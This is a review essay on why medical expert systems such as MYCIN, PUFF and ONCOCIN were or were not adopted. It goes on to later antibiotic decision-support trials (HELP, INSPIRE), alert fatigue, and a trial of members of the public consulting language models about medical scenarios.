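A lung function test measures how much air the lungs hold, how fast the patient can blow it out and how well oxygen passes into the blood. At Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco, a specialist in lung physiology read the measurements, decided what kind of lung disease the patient had and how severe it was, and dictated a report for someone to type. The physiologists had thought for years about a program that could do this, but they could not state their criteria as a straightforward procedure.

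*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) describes how the hospital and Stanford used EMYCIN ("Essential MYCIN") to solve the problem. EMYCIN was MYCIN without its knowledge of infections. It kept the rule interpreter, the explanations and the tools for adding rules. The physiologists found it easier to write their criteria as rules, and a small version was working well within a few months. It had 64 rules, compared with MYCIN's 450.

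One of these rules concerns how fast air leaves the lungs in the middle of a forced breath out. If the rate is 35–45% of normal for the patient's sex and build, and the total volume breathed out is more than 80% of normal, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.5, that the airways are moderately obstructed. A 69-year-old woman whom the laboratory tested in May 1980 met both conditions, with values of 39% and 86%. PUFF also took account of other signs, such as high airway resistance, and reported that the obstruction was moderately severe. A physiologist had made the same diagnosis in a report dictated in 1976, based on similar measurements of the same woman.

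The EMYCIN version ran on SUMEX and questioned its user, just as MYCIN did. Aikins and colleagues thought this would be inefficient and rather impractical in a hospital. They therefore translated the rules into BASIC, a simple programming language, for a PDP-11, a minicomputer on the same site as the laboratory. From then on, a report was produced as follows:

1. The laboratory's equipment measures the patient's breathing, and the results go into a file on the computer.
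2. The program runs in batch mode, which means that it works through the file without anyone at the keyboard. Where MYCIN would have asked the doctor a question, PUFF retrieves the next value from the file.
3. It drafts a report with the measurements, an interpretation and a diagnosis.
4. A physiologist checks the draft and, if necessary, edits it on the computer.
5. The laboratory prints the final version, a physician signs it and it goes into the patient's record.

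By 1983 PUFF was handling about ten patients a day and had interpreted more than 4,000 cases. The physiologists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of their edits added a comparison with the patient's earlier tests, which PUFF could not make because its rules covered only one visit.

The 85% figure is hard to interpret by itself, since a busy physiologist might sign a plausible draft without reading it closely. An evaluation in which the doctors worked independently of the program is better evidence. The team adjusted PUFF on 107 old cases until the physiologist who had supplied its rules was satisfied. They then froze the program and ran it on 144 new cases, which this physiologist and one from another medical center also interpreted separately. Two readings counted as agreeing if their severity grades were at most one apart, except that "normal" and "mild" counted as a disagreement.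 By this measure, PUFF agreed with its own expert in 96% of cases and with the outside physiologist in 89%, while the two doctors agreed with each other in 92%.

Agreement of this kind is easier to reach than it sounds, because two readers also agree whenever neither finds a particular disease. A progress report by the PUFF/VM Project, from about 1980, includes a stricter comparison that used an early set of rules on 144 cases. When the first physiologist had diagnosed poor transfer of gas into the blood, the second physiologist came within one grade of that diagnosis in only 60% of cases, and PUFF in 80%. The second physiologist tended not to make this diagnosis at all. PUFF's rules evidently reflected one specialist's habits as well as knowledge. This was probably acceptable in the laboratory where that specialist worked, but another hospital might have wanted different rules.

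Aikins and colleagues believed the staff accepted PUFF because it was accurate, gave enough explanation for them to spot a wrong diagnosis, took less of a physician's time than dictating, and required very little extra effort from technicians. These reasons come from the developers, not from a survey, but they fit the way the laboratory worked, since the physiologists had always had to produce a report and PUFF gave them a draft.

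PUFF also had the institutional support that MYCIN lacked. The hospital's own computer staff took over maintenance, and the hospital version grew to about 400 rules. Rewriting PUFF was feasible because the program was small and the clinicians were eager to have it, whereas MYCIN's developers had not thought a rewrite worthwhile. However, the BASIC and EMYCIN versions of PUFF became incompatible, so a change to one was sometimes difficult to make in the other.

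### A link that the group did build

The same project casts some doubt on whether the missing laboratory link was a firm obstacle for MYCIN. Besides PUFF, the project was developing VM (Ventilator Manager), a program that interpreted measurements from intensive-care patients on breathing machines. VM needed new data every 2 to 10 minutes, too often for anyone to type it in, so around 1980 the SUMEX staff wrote software to connect Stanford's machines by telephone to the hospital's computer, some fifty miles away. According to the PUFF/VM Project, the link was in its final tests.

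The VM link suggests that the lack of resources MYCIN's developers had cited was partly a matter of priorities, since VM needed a connection to work and MYCIN did not. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because a research link can fail occasionally without harming anyone, whereas doctors on a ward would have needed a reliable one. Even with automatic data, VM did not go into service straight away. The project had so far demonstrated it only on patient data recorded on magnetic tape, and still had to extend its rules and test its advice.

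### ONCOCIN: advice attached to a form

Many patients at Stanford's cancer clinic were taking part in experiments that compared treatments. Each experiment had a protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, that set out the drugs, doses and tests. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues (1981), in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, point out that no doctor was likely to remember even one protocol in full, and that a major cancer center might be using 30 to 60 of them. In a busy clinic, doctors often relied on memory anyway. As a result, some patients received too much or too little of a drug, and the experiments' data were sometimes incomplete.

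ONCOCIN applied the protocol to the patient the doctor was seeing. One of its rules covers patients restarting treatment after a doctor has cut short a cycle of certain drug combinations. If their blood counts do not require a reduced dose, the rule sets the dose at 75% of the previous one.

The team used EMYCIN for a prototype of ONCOCIN but built most of the final program from scratch. EMYCIN assumed a single consultation, whereas chemotherapy goes on for months and the right dose depends partly on how the patient's results are changing. ONCOCIN also had to work forwards from whatever the doctor chose to enter. It is therefore a less direct descendant of MYCIN than PUFF was, and some of its success may be due to the new design.

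Work began in July 1979. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that one of the first tasks was to study how information moved through the clinic. The team also asked the clinic's fellows, qualified doctors who were training as cancer specialists, what they thought of computers. An industrial engineer advised on the design of the screen and keys. Programmers repeatedly showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience and revised them in response to comments until everyone was satisfied.

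The study of the clinic was useful because the doctors already had to fill in a flow sheet for every patient in an experiment. This was a large paper form with a column for each visit. ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen, with the earlier visits beside the new column. A consultation began when the doctor filled in this required form, so the doctor did not have to decide separately to ask a computer for advice.

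On the morning of a visit, a printed summary went into the patient's chart with the diagnosis, the expected chemotherapy and any recent abnormal results. The doctor examined the patient, then went to a terminal in the clinic to fill in the new column. One part of the program accepted the entries while another worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when the doctor had finished. The doctor could accept or change it. A printer at the front desk then produced a list of tests to order and the date of the next appointment.

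All this took 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal, and doctors could use the program on their own after 30 minutes of training. They entered numbers on a special pad with 21 keys. Ten were digits, arranged as on a push-button telephone because the designers could assume every doctor had used one. Other keys were for "yes", "no" and moving around the form, with labels such as "Next Blank". The designers avoided the word "field", which only programmers would have understood. They had considered light pens and touch screens but thought them too expensive or too unreliable.

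Unlike MYCIN, ONCOCIN let doctors enter the facts in any order. They could also leave items blank, as they could on paper, except for the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation therapy, which mattered most for choosing the treatment.

### The first users and their complaints

In May 1981, eight fellows began using ONCOCIN three mornings a week for patients with lymphoma (cancer of the lymphatic system). The group deliberately started with few patients and protocols, and added more as the doctors got used to the program. It also hired a data manager to train the doctors, keep the records up to date and help whenever the program was running. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* calls this role particularly crucial and warns that the wrong person in it could make the program seem like an imposition.

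Despite nearly two years of preparation, the doctors soon found faults that the designers had not foreseen:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The program interrupted data entry to ask for facts that were not on the usual form | It put the questions lower down on the form, and doctors could ignore them |
| It demanded a reason for even trivial changes to a dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size | Cancer specialists on the team set a range for each drug within which no reason was necessary |
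| Doctors still had to dictate a progress note after each visit | The program wrote the note from the entries and printed it for signature |
| Some patients came outside the three mornings, so their computer records fell behind | The group made the program available whenever such a patient had an appointment |

The progress note immediately made doctors want to use the program more, because it saved them the time they would have spent dictating. It also gave them a reason to enter the data carefully, since the quality of the note depended on what they typed.

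Running ONCOCIN at all hours meant sharing the computer with other researchers at busy times. The group added a warning for when responses were likely to be slow, so that doctors could decide not to start. Many carried on anyway, although MYCIN's developers had expected such delays to make doctors reject a program. The fellows who waited needed a completed form and a note at the end, so they had more reason to wait than someone who only wanted a second opinion.

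### What became of ONCOCIN

The group carried out three formal studies of the first version, on doctors' attitudes, the recording of data and the quality of treatment decisions. Kent, Shortliffe and colleagues (1985), in *Improvement in Data Collection Through Physician Use of a Computer-Based Chemotherapy Treatment Consultant*, reported that data collection improved when doctors used the program, though this does not show that patients received better treatment. The improvement matters for experiments that depend on complete records, and it suggests that letting doctors leave blanks did not do the harm one might expect.

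ONCOCIN spread slowly. In 1985, four years after its introduction, SUMEX-AIM's annual report still described its use as limited. Lymphoma clinics used it three mornings a week, and a breast cancer clinic used it one day a week. It did not spread further because the group could not guarantee reasonable response times for more clinics on the time-shared computer. The group therefore put little effort into adding protocols to this version. It rewrote the program for single-user Xerox workstations and applied for money to try them in private cancer practices in San Jose and Fresno.

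ONCOCIN's workstation version reached the Stanford clinic in mid-1986. SUMEX-AIM's 1988 report describes it as a completely different program, with a new display, a new way of representing knowledge, and protocols that cancer specialists could enter on graphical forms. Andy Zelenetz, a doctor in the clinic, took main responsibility for making sure it met its goals. He asked that doctors be able to keep records in it even before anyone had entered the patient's full protocol, so at least one doctor valued the electronic form without the advice. By 1988, nine years after the work began, more fellows were in training and the University of Pittsburgh had a copy to evaluate, but ONCOCIN was still mainly a Stanford research project.

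Hospitals eventually adopted something similar. *Teams, Tools, Processes and Resources to Manage Oncologic Clinical Decision Support* describes how City of Hope, an American cancer center, now keeps its chemotherapy protocols in the software doctors use to order treatment. Its executives appointed a medical director to work with a pharmacist on the protocols, and asked the two for a business case setting out what it would take to keep the protocols up to date. Research grants had paid for this kind of work at Stanford in the 1980s.

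### Added work and replaced work

The three programs differed in most of the respects that could have affected their use:

| | MYCIN | PUFF | ONCOCIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Doctor typed answers to 50 or 60 questions | Files of measurements already on the hospital's computer | Doctor filled in a flow sheet on screen |
| Time | Up to 30–60 minutes when the computer was busy, all of it extra | Less physician time than dictating, and very little extra technician time | 5–7 minutes, in place of the paper form and later the dictated note |
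| Machine | Time-shared research computer | Minicomputer on the laboratory's site | Time-shared research computer, then workstations |
| Who wanted it | Mainly its developers, while most doctors seemed satisfied without it | Physiologists who had already tried to design such a program | Cancer specialists who helped to build it |
| Outcome | No use in patient care | Routine service, with over 4,000 cases by 1983 | Limited use in one clinic from 1981 |

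In its early years, ONCOCIN had almost no data integration, so doctors entered current results by hand. Like MYCIN, it ran on a time-shared research computer. Yet doctors used it while treating patients, so manual data entry alone cannot explain why a clinic doesn't adopt a program.

Whether entering the information was added work or replaced work seems to have mattered more. Entry is added work if the doctor would not otherwise have recorded the information at that point, and replaced work if it takes over a task the doctor had to do anyway. The net time a program takes is the time spent using it minus the time it saves. MYCIN saved no time, whereas ONCOCIN saved the time doctors would have spent on the paper flow sheet and later on the progress note. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* does not report how long either took, so ONCOCIN may have added or saved a little time overall,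 but the difference was certainly much smaller than 5 to 7 minutes per visit.

Because ONCOCIN replaced a record-keeping task, doctors would receive its advice as a "by-product", as SUMEX-AIM's 1988 report calls it, whether or not they thought they needed help. MYCIN, by contrast, depended on doctors recognising that they needed help. ONCOCIN's form also came up at each patient's visit, so doctors used the program often enough to remember how it worked.

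MYCIN may not have been able to use the same approach. ONCOCIN depended on an existing form that contained most of what the program needed, and the clinic had this form only because its patients were in experiments. A doctor prescribing an antibiotic wrote a short order, which contained very few of the facts MYCIN needed. To get them without extra typing, MYCIN would have needed an electronic patient record, which Stanford's wards did not have. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City later built antibiotic advice into its record system. Where no suitable form exists, drawing data from existing systems may be the only way to avoid adding work.

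### Easier tasks and willing users

PUFF had a much easier task than MYCIN. All its data came from one laboratory and the patient's history. It needed little knowledge of the rest of medicine, whereas Aikins and colleagues note that MYCIN's results often suffered because it lacked knowledge of patients' other diseases. PUFF also recommended no urgent treatment, and its immediate user was a specialist who could check the draft against the figures. A hospital could therefore reasonably have accepted PUFF and refused MYCIN, even if both had been equally convenient.

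ONCOCIN's task was harder than PUFF's but better defined than MYCIN's. Most of the knowledge was already written down in the protocols, and Shortliffe and colleagues acknowledge that several other centers were encoding much of it without AI techniques. These efforts show that cancer specialists had recognised the problem for themselves.

Both programs also had unusually willing users. The physiologists at Pacific Medical Center already used computers in their daily work, and Stanford's cancer specialists were members of ONCOCIN's research team. The Stanford group chose both tasks partly because doctors seemed likely to accept a program for them. A more convenient program for antibiotic advice would have allowed a much clearer comparison with MYCIN.

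The evidence for ONCOCIN is also weaker because its developers ran it themselves. Eight fellows at a university hospital used it a few mornings a week, with a data manager employed by the research project on hand to solve their problems and keep the records current. The data manager had taken over some of the work that the doctors no longer noticed. A private practice would have had to find someone to do the same job or persuade its doctors to manage without one.

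## Trials of advice built into hospital record systems

If doctors avoided MYCIN because it required typing at a separate terminal, they should be more willing to use software that bases its antibiotic advice on data already in the patient's record. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City began using such software in the 1980s. Researchers have since tested another kind in four large randomised trials at an American hospital chain.

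### Antibiotic advice at LDS Hospital

LDS Hospital, a private 520-bed hospital, ran a computer system called HELP, which stored patients' records and medical rules together. Gardner, Pryor and Warner (1999), in *The HELP Hospital Information System*, trace the idea to an emergency in the unit for heart-surgery patients. A yellow light warned that one patient's measurements were drifting, but the nurse could not tell from the computer what was wrong. Warner, who was visiting, went through the data with the surgeons, and they realised that the patient was bleeding around the heart and had to go back to the operating room. Warner's group wanted the computer to detect that pattern automatically the next time.

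By the late 1990s the laboratory's computer sent every result to HELP in coded form, including the organisms grown from patients' samples. Pharmacy records, nurses' notes and readings from bedside monitors went into the same database. HELP ran the relevant rules whenever a new item arrived, a method called forward chaining, so nobody had to start a consultation. For instance, it paged the nurse if a patient's potassium came back dangerously high.

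In *Making clinical decisions on facts not feelings*, Evans, one of the program's developers, explains that identifying patients whose current antibiotic does not treat their infection requires both pharmacy and microbiology data.

Nurses, therapists and pharmacists still had to type in much of this data as part of their own work, at terminals beside virtually every bed, while doctors mainly read what others had entered. The hospital also ran HELP as a routine service. In 1982 it moved the system to computers with duplicate parts, and by 1997 HELP was down for only about two minutes a day.

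It was first used in infectious disease in 1985, to remind doctors about antibiotics that prevent wound infections after surgery. A 1989 study reported that reminders raised the share of suitable patients who received these drugs properly from 40% to 58%, while wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. The hospital later put the reminders on the surgical schedule, which staff had to consult anyway, and by 1994 the share had reached 99.1%.

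Pestotnik and associates then studied all 162,196 patients whom the hospital discharged between 1988 and 1994. During those years, the hospital was adding guidelines agreed by its own doctors to HELP. Gardner and colleagues summarise the results. Antibiotics fell from 24.8% to 12.9% of the pharmacy's drug spending. Their cost per treated patient, adjusted for inflation, fell from $122.66 to $51.90, and harmful reactions to them fell by 30%. The death rate among all patients fell from 3.65% to 2.65%.

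The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this was due to the software. Over seven years a hospital also changes its staff, its surgical methods and the drugs it buys. The patients were, if anything, sicker towards the end, which makes the fall in deaths more impressive but doesn't explain it. Contrary to expectation, broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria and which hospitals try to use sparingly, rose from 24% to 47% of all antibiotic use. The figures on surgery are the most convincing, because the change was large and was exactly the one the reminders were meant to produce.

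*A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents* (Evans and colleagues, 1998) describes the most ambitious version, an "antibiotic assistant" for intensive care. According to Relias Media's summary of the paper, the assistant drew on laboratory and X-ray results, the patient's allergies and a running record of which drugs still worked against the hospital's bacteria. MYCIN had to get much of this information from the doctor. After the hospital introduced the assistant, doctors ordered fewer drugs to which patients were allergic, fewer excessive doses and fewer drugs that the laboratory had shown would not work. Costs and lengths of stay also fell.

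Here too, Evans and colleagues compared patients with those treated before the program arrived. The drop in allergy errors is easy to attribute to the program, which could check orders against recorded allergies. Changes in broader outcomes, such as deaths, are harder to attribute to it. *Impact of computerized antibiotic decision support program on length of stay*, a table based on a 1999 paper by Burke and Pestotnik, gives a death rate at LDS Hospital of 8.7% in 1994 and 5.2% in 1998. Better antibiotic choices may have saved some patients, but the rate fell by two fifths in four years, which is too much to attribute to one program without knowing how death rates changed in similar units that did not have it.

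The program spread less than its results might suggest. Nine hospitals in the same group had HELP by 1998, and six of them had microbiology data in it, but only three ran its infectious-disease functions, so at least three had the data but not the advice. Newer installations generally had fewer functions, so the other hospitals may not have added these yet.

### The INSPIRE trials

The INSPIRE trials, which began in 2018, supplied the missing comparison group and addressed a narrower problem than MYCIN's. While waiting for culture results, doctors often give patients with pneumonia a broad-spectrum drug in case the bacteria are resistant to the usual ones. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about half of such patients receive these drugs unnecessarily. Even brief use can cause side effects and encourage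 resistance.

Their program works inside the system that doctors use to order drugs:

1. A doctor orders a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia outside intensive care, within 72 hours of admission. The order form already requires a reason for every antibiotic, so the program knows that the doctor suspects pneumonia.
2. The program estimates the risk that the patient has the organism for which doctors usually reserve that drug. For vancomycin, this is MRSA, a resistant form of a common skin bacterium. The estimate uses more than 50 items, including earlier cultures, recent antibiotics, other illnesses and how often the hospital finds the organism.
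3. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a narrower antibiotic and offers to substitute it with one click.
4. The doctor accepts the substitution or overrides it and carries on.

This is close to the prescription monitor the Stanford group first planned. The doctor types nothing extra and sees nothing unless the order looks unnecessary.

The trial covered 59 hospitals belonging to HCA Healthcare, the largest private chain of community hospitals in the United States. It was cluster-randomised: the researchers assigned whole hospitals to each group, because a doctor who learned from a prompt about one patient might also have treated patients in the comparison group differently, making the effect harder to measure. In 29 hospitals, doctors received the prompts, along with monthly coaching calls, teaching about the risk estimates, and reports on individual doctors' prescribing. The other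 30 hospitals continued their usual efforts to improve prescribing, with quarterly calls.

The main measure was days of broad-spectrum therapy during a patient's first three days in hospital, with each drug counted separately on each day. The rate per 1,000 patient-days fell from 613.9 to 428.5 in the hospitals with prompts and from 633.0 to 615.2 in the others. Allowing for differences between hospitals, the reduction was 28.4% (95% confidence interval 22.2% to 34.1%). Patients were no more likely to end up in intensive care (6.7% against 6.9%), and length of stay did not differ significantly.

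These outcomes suggest that the narrower drugs were safe, but not that patients recovered better. The expected benefits, such as less resistance, would mostly go to later patients, and the trial did not measure them.

### Most doctors overrode the prompt

The prompt rarely changed doctors' minds at the moment of ordering. Of the 4,718 patients whose orders triggered it, doctors switched only 591 (12.5%) to a narrower drug. Most of the improvement came earlier, because doctors in the hospitals with prompts were less likely to choose a broad-spectrum drug in the first place (26.1% of patients against 35.5%).

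During the trial, 38.1% of patients in the hospitals with prompts received any broad-spectrum drug in the first three days, compared with 50.1% in the others, a gap of 12 percentage points. Roughly four fifths of that gap, 9.4 points, came from different first choices, made before any prompt appeared. The 591 switches, equal to 2.6% of all patients in the hospitals with prompts, account for nearly all the rest.

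Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that resistant bacteria were rarer than they thought, or they may have ordered the narrower drug to avoid another interruption. They could also have avoided the prompt by giving a different reason for the antibiotic, but they recorded pneumonia as the reason about equally often in both groups (80.0% and 80.4%). The coaching and the reports on individual doctors may also have changed prescribing, and Gohil and colleagues concede that they cannot separate these effects from the prompt's. They think the prompt played a prominent part because prescribing changed within three months, faster than education usually changes it. That is reasonable, but a third group of hospitals with coaching and no prompts would have settled the question.

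Gohil and colleagues also suggest that the prompt reassured doctors about legal risk. The record showed that the patient's estimated risk had been low when the doctor chose the narrower drug, which would help justify the choice if a culture later grew a resistant organism.

### Later INSPIRE results

The team tested prompts for urinary infections in the same 59 hospitals. It then tested prompts for abdominal and skin infections in 92 hospitals, comparing 2023, when the prompts were in use, with a 2019 baseline. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2025) summarise the urinary trial in *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024*. The results of the other two trials are in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Abdominal Infection* (2025) and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients Hospitalized With Skin and Soft Tissue Infection*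 (2025).

Two follow-up studies used the same data. The first examined whether doctors merely delayed broad-spectrum drugs until the prompts stopped after the third day. CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports that they did not, and that 65–84% of the initial reductions lasted for the rest of the stay. The second, *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026), covered 36,861 patients with cancer, for whom doctors are especially reluctant to use narrower drugs.

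| Infection | Patients in the trial | Reduction in first three days | Reduction after third day | Reduction in first three days, cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 96,451 | 28% | 22% | 27% |
| Urinary | 127,403 | 17% | 11% | 24% |
| Skin and soft tissue | 118,562 | 28% | 23% | 17% |
| Abdominal | 198,480 | 35% | 23% | 24% |

Four trials with results in the same direction are strong evidence that the whole package works in these hospitals. The evidence on safety is a little less complete. In the abdominal trial, the researchers could not rule out that patients in the prompt group went to intensive care slightly sooner. The trial also included too few cancer patients with very low white cell counts, who are most at risk from infection, to show whether the approach was safe for them.

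All four trials took place in one company's hospitals, and a research team provided the coaching. In a commentary quoted by the NIH Collaboratory's *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025), Joshua Brown of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center says the next big question is how well the intervention will scale.

### Advice that did not change prescribing

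Other programs have had less success with similar tasks. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which Mann and colleagues tested a tool built into the electronic health record. Few clinicians used it and prescribing did not change, so a tool built into the record can evidently still be an extra task.

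In Cambodia, researchers randomised 30 health centres to use a decision program for patients with fever or to continue as usual. *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports that 56.1% of patients received antibiotics with the program and 60.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Clinicians often did not follow the program's advice, prescribing antibiotics to 45.6% of the patients for whom it did not recommend them.

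Kwan and colleagues (2020) pooled controlled trials of decision support across medicine and found only a modest average improvement in care. The average covers programs as different as INSPIRE's prompts and Mann's tool, so it is a poor predictor of how any particular one will perform. It is more useful as a warning to hospitals that expect a new program to do as well as the best published examples.

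The newest review close to MYCIN's task is *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025). It covers hospital software that influences the choice of antibiotic before culture results are known, but its search ended in February 2024, two months before the first INSPIRE results appeared. Including INSPIRE would add several hundred thousand patients, nearly all from one hospital chain.

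### Which features go with success

Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) collected trials of decision support and compared the features of programs that improved care with those of programs that did not. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) for preventive management of COPD patients*, successful programs fitted into the workflow, gave advice at the time and place of the decision, and recommended an action. Automatic advice within the workflow had the strongest association with success.

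MYCIN recommended specific drugs and doses but lacked the other two features, while INSPIRE's prompts have all three. On its face, the review is the best statistical support for the view that MYCIN went unused because it fit poorly into clinical workflow.

It is weaker support than it looks, because Kawamoto and colleagues compared different programs in different trials. Nobody had randomly decided which programs would give their advice automatically. Suppose, as an invented example, that programs for simple tasks, such as reminders about vaccinations, succeed in 80% of trials and programs for complex tasks in 40%, and that automatic delivery makes no difference to either. Simple advice is easier to automate, so developers automate it more often:

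| | Trials of simple tasks | Trials of complex tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic advice | 30 | 10 | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Advice on request | 5 | 25 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

In this example, automatic advice appears much better even though it has no effect. Differences in hospital funding could produce the same pattern, because a hospital that can afford to build advice into its record system can probably also afford trainers, technical support and people to keep the rules current.

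Statistical adjustment can help, but only for differences that someone has recorded, and there are few trials relative to the number of possible explanations. *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing* (Mollon, Chong and colleagues, 2009) set out to examine 28 features and found 41 suitable trials. The features also tend to occur together, since a prompt that appears automatically during ordering almost by definition appears at the time and place of the decision.

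Automatic delivery probably still matters, because doctors often leave optional tools unopened. *Asthma clinical decision support systems in primary care*, a 2026 review, found three trials that measured how often clinicians used such a tool when they could have, and the rates were 8%, 20% and 34%. If doctors open a tool for 20% of patients and it changes half of those decisions, it affects only 10% of patients. Automatic advice removes this limit. To measure how much automatic delivery helps, researchers would have to give the same advice automatically in some hospitals and on request in others.

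### Alert fatigue

Automatic advice interrupts people who did not ask for it, which MYCIN never did. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes it as a shift from thinking about each alert to dismissing alerts by habit. The review cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' self-reports, and wards with many alerts may also be busier in other ways.

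Doctors override 49–96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system, according to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*. An override is not necessarily a mistake. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that each additional alert made an override more likely, but some of those alerts were for repeat prescriptions of a painkiller that the patient was already taking without trouble, so overriding them was probably sensible. However, a doctor who gets used to dismissing pointless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

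Override rates are also a poor guide to whether advice works. Doctors rejected 87.5% of INSPIRE's pneumonia prompts, towards the upper end of the range for drug-interaction alerts, yet the hospitals with prompts used far fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts without losing their benefit. *Data-Driven Implementation Trials* describes how NYU Langone Health in New York randomly showed staff different versions of a reminder about flu vaccination. New wording hardly changed how often the reminder appeared. The team then removed the button for dismissing it and stopped it from appearing in areas where staff carry out procedures. Reminders fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and staff ordered as many vaccinations as before. This took experiments and repeated revision after the reminder was already in use, so someone had to be responsible for the work.

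### Was data entry solved long ago?

In *The End of Human Doctors – Understanding Medicine*, an essay written some forty years after MYCIN, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner finds the usual explanations for the program's disuse unsatisfying, because typing and the limits of 1970s computers are problems that were solved long ago. Software can now extract facts from electronic records, yet doctors still use neither MYCIN nor almost any of its successors.

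Oakden-Rayner argues that experienced doctors choose an antibiotic in seconds, mostly by recognising a familiar pattern, and spend their time examining the patient and interpreting tests. Automating that choice with MYCIN would therefore have saved only a few seconds, and no hospital would overhaul its systems for that.

The objection is right that access to data is not enough. Mann's tool was inside the record and clinicians ignored it, and several hospitals with HELP did not use its antibiotic advice. The objection also explains why few doctors missed MYCIN, but it does not account for the return of computer advice on antibiotics. LDS Hospital had such advice from 1985, and INSPIRE's prompts have since changed prescribing across dozens of hospitals. These programs are easy to overlook as successors to MYCIN because they involve no consultation and ask very few questions.

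Oakden-Rayner also measures such a program's value by the time it saves the doctor. INSPIRE instead tried to change a decision that doctors already made quickly, and too often in favour of broad-spectrum drugs. About half of the pneumonia patients were receiving these drugs before the trial, while fewer than 4% of those tested had an organism that required them. An individual doctor has little reason to look for help with this choice, since a broad-spectrum drug feels safer for the patient being treated and the harm from resistance is spread across everyone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for the pneumonia trial, and HCA contributed its own staff and systems. Those institutions wanted the change, and they could show the prompt to doctors who had not asked for it.

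Data entry is also less thoroughly solved than the objection assumes. INSPIRE's program still relied on the doctor to enter the suspected diagnosis, and it had records of earlier hospital stays only if they had been at HCA hospitals. *Quality of prenatal and maternal care* describes a program for rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The program's designers worked from Kawamoto's list of features but could not entirely avoid double entry, because patients also went to clinics that lacked the software.

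INSPIRE's designers avoided the remaining gaps by choosing a question that could be answered from the record. Whether a patient is likely to have a resistant organism depends largely on past cultures, past treatment and local infection rates, all of which hospitals store as codes. MYCIN was meant to identify the organism causing the illness, which also required information about what doctors noticed at the bedside. Doctors still record much of that in ordinary sentences, if they record it at all.

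## Trials of language models used alone and inside the medical record

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use a doctor's free-text notes without anyone first turning them into codes, which neither MYCIN nor INSPIRE's prompts could do. But the model still has to be given the facts of the case. In the trials so far, a person typed them in, the model read them from the medical record, or it worked from a recording of the visit.

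Most of these trials used models from 2024, which were much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The trials are therefore better evidence about how people and clinics use a model than about how good models are now.

### When a member of the public types in the case

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK were given written medical scenarios to act out between August and October 2024. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had drawn up lists of relevant conditions.

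The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

Without a user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than that, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high. To find out where the difference arose, the researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions:

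| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% |

Participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as their conversations with the model did. Participants using the model identified relevant conditions less often than the model alone, by roughly 60 percentage points. About 26 of those points were lost because the model didn't mention a relevant condition in the conversation, and about 34 because participants left out one it had mentioned.

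Missing facts explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In 7 of these the user mentioned more symptoms later, and in the other 9 the user did not. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

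Some of the loss may also come from the chat format. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did but well below the models' rate when they were given the scenario directly.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than at random from what the models had offered. It would be a little harsh to say that they ignored correct advice, because the right suggestions came mixed with wrong ones and did not give them a clear answer.

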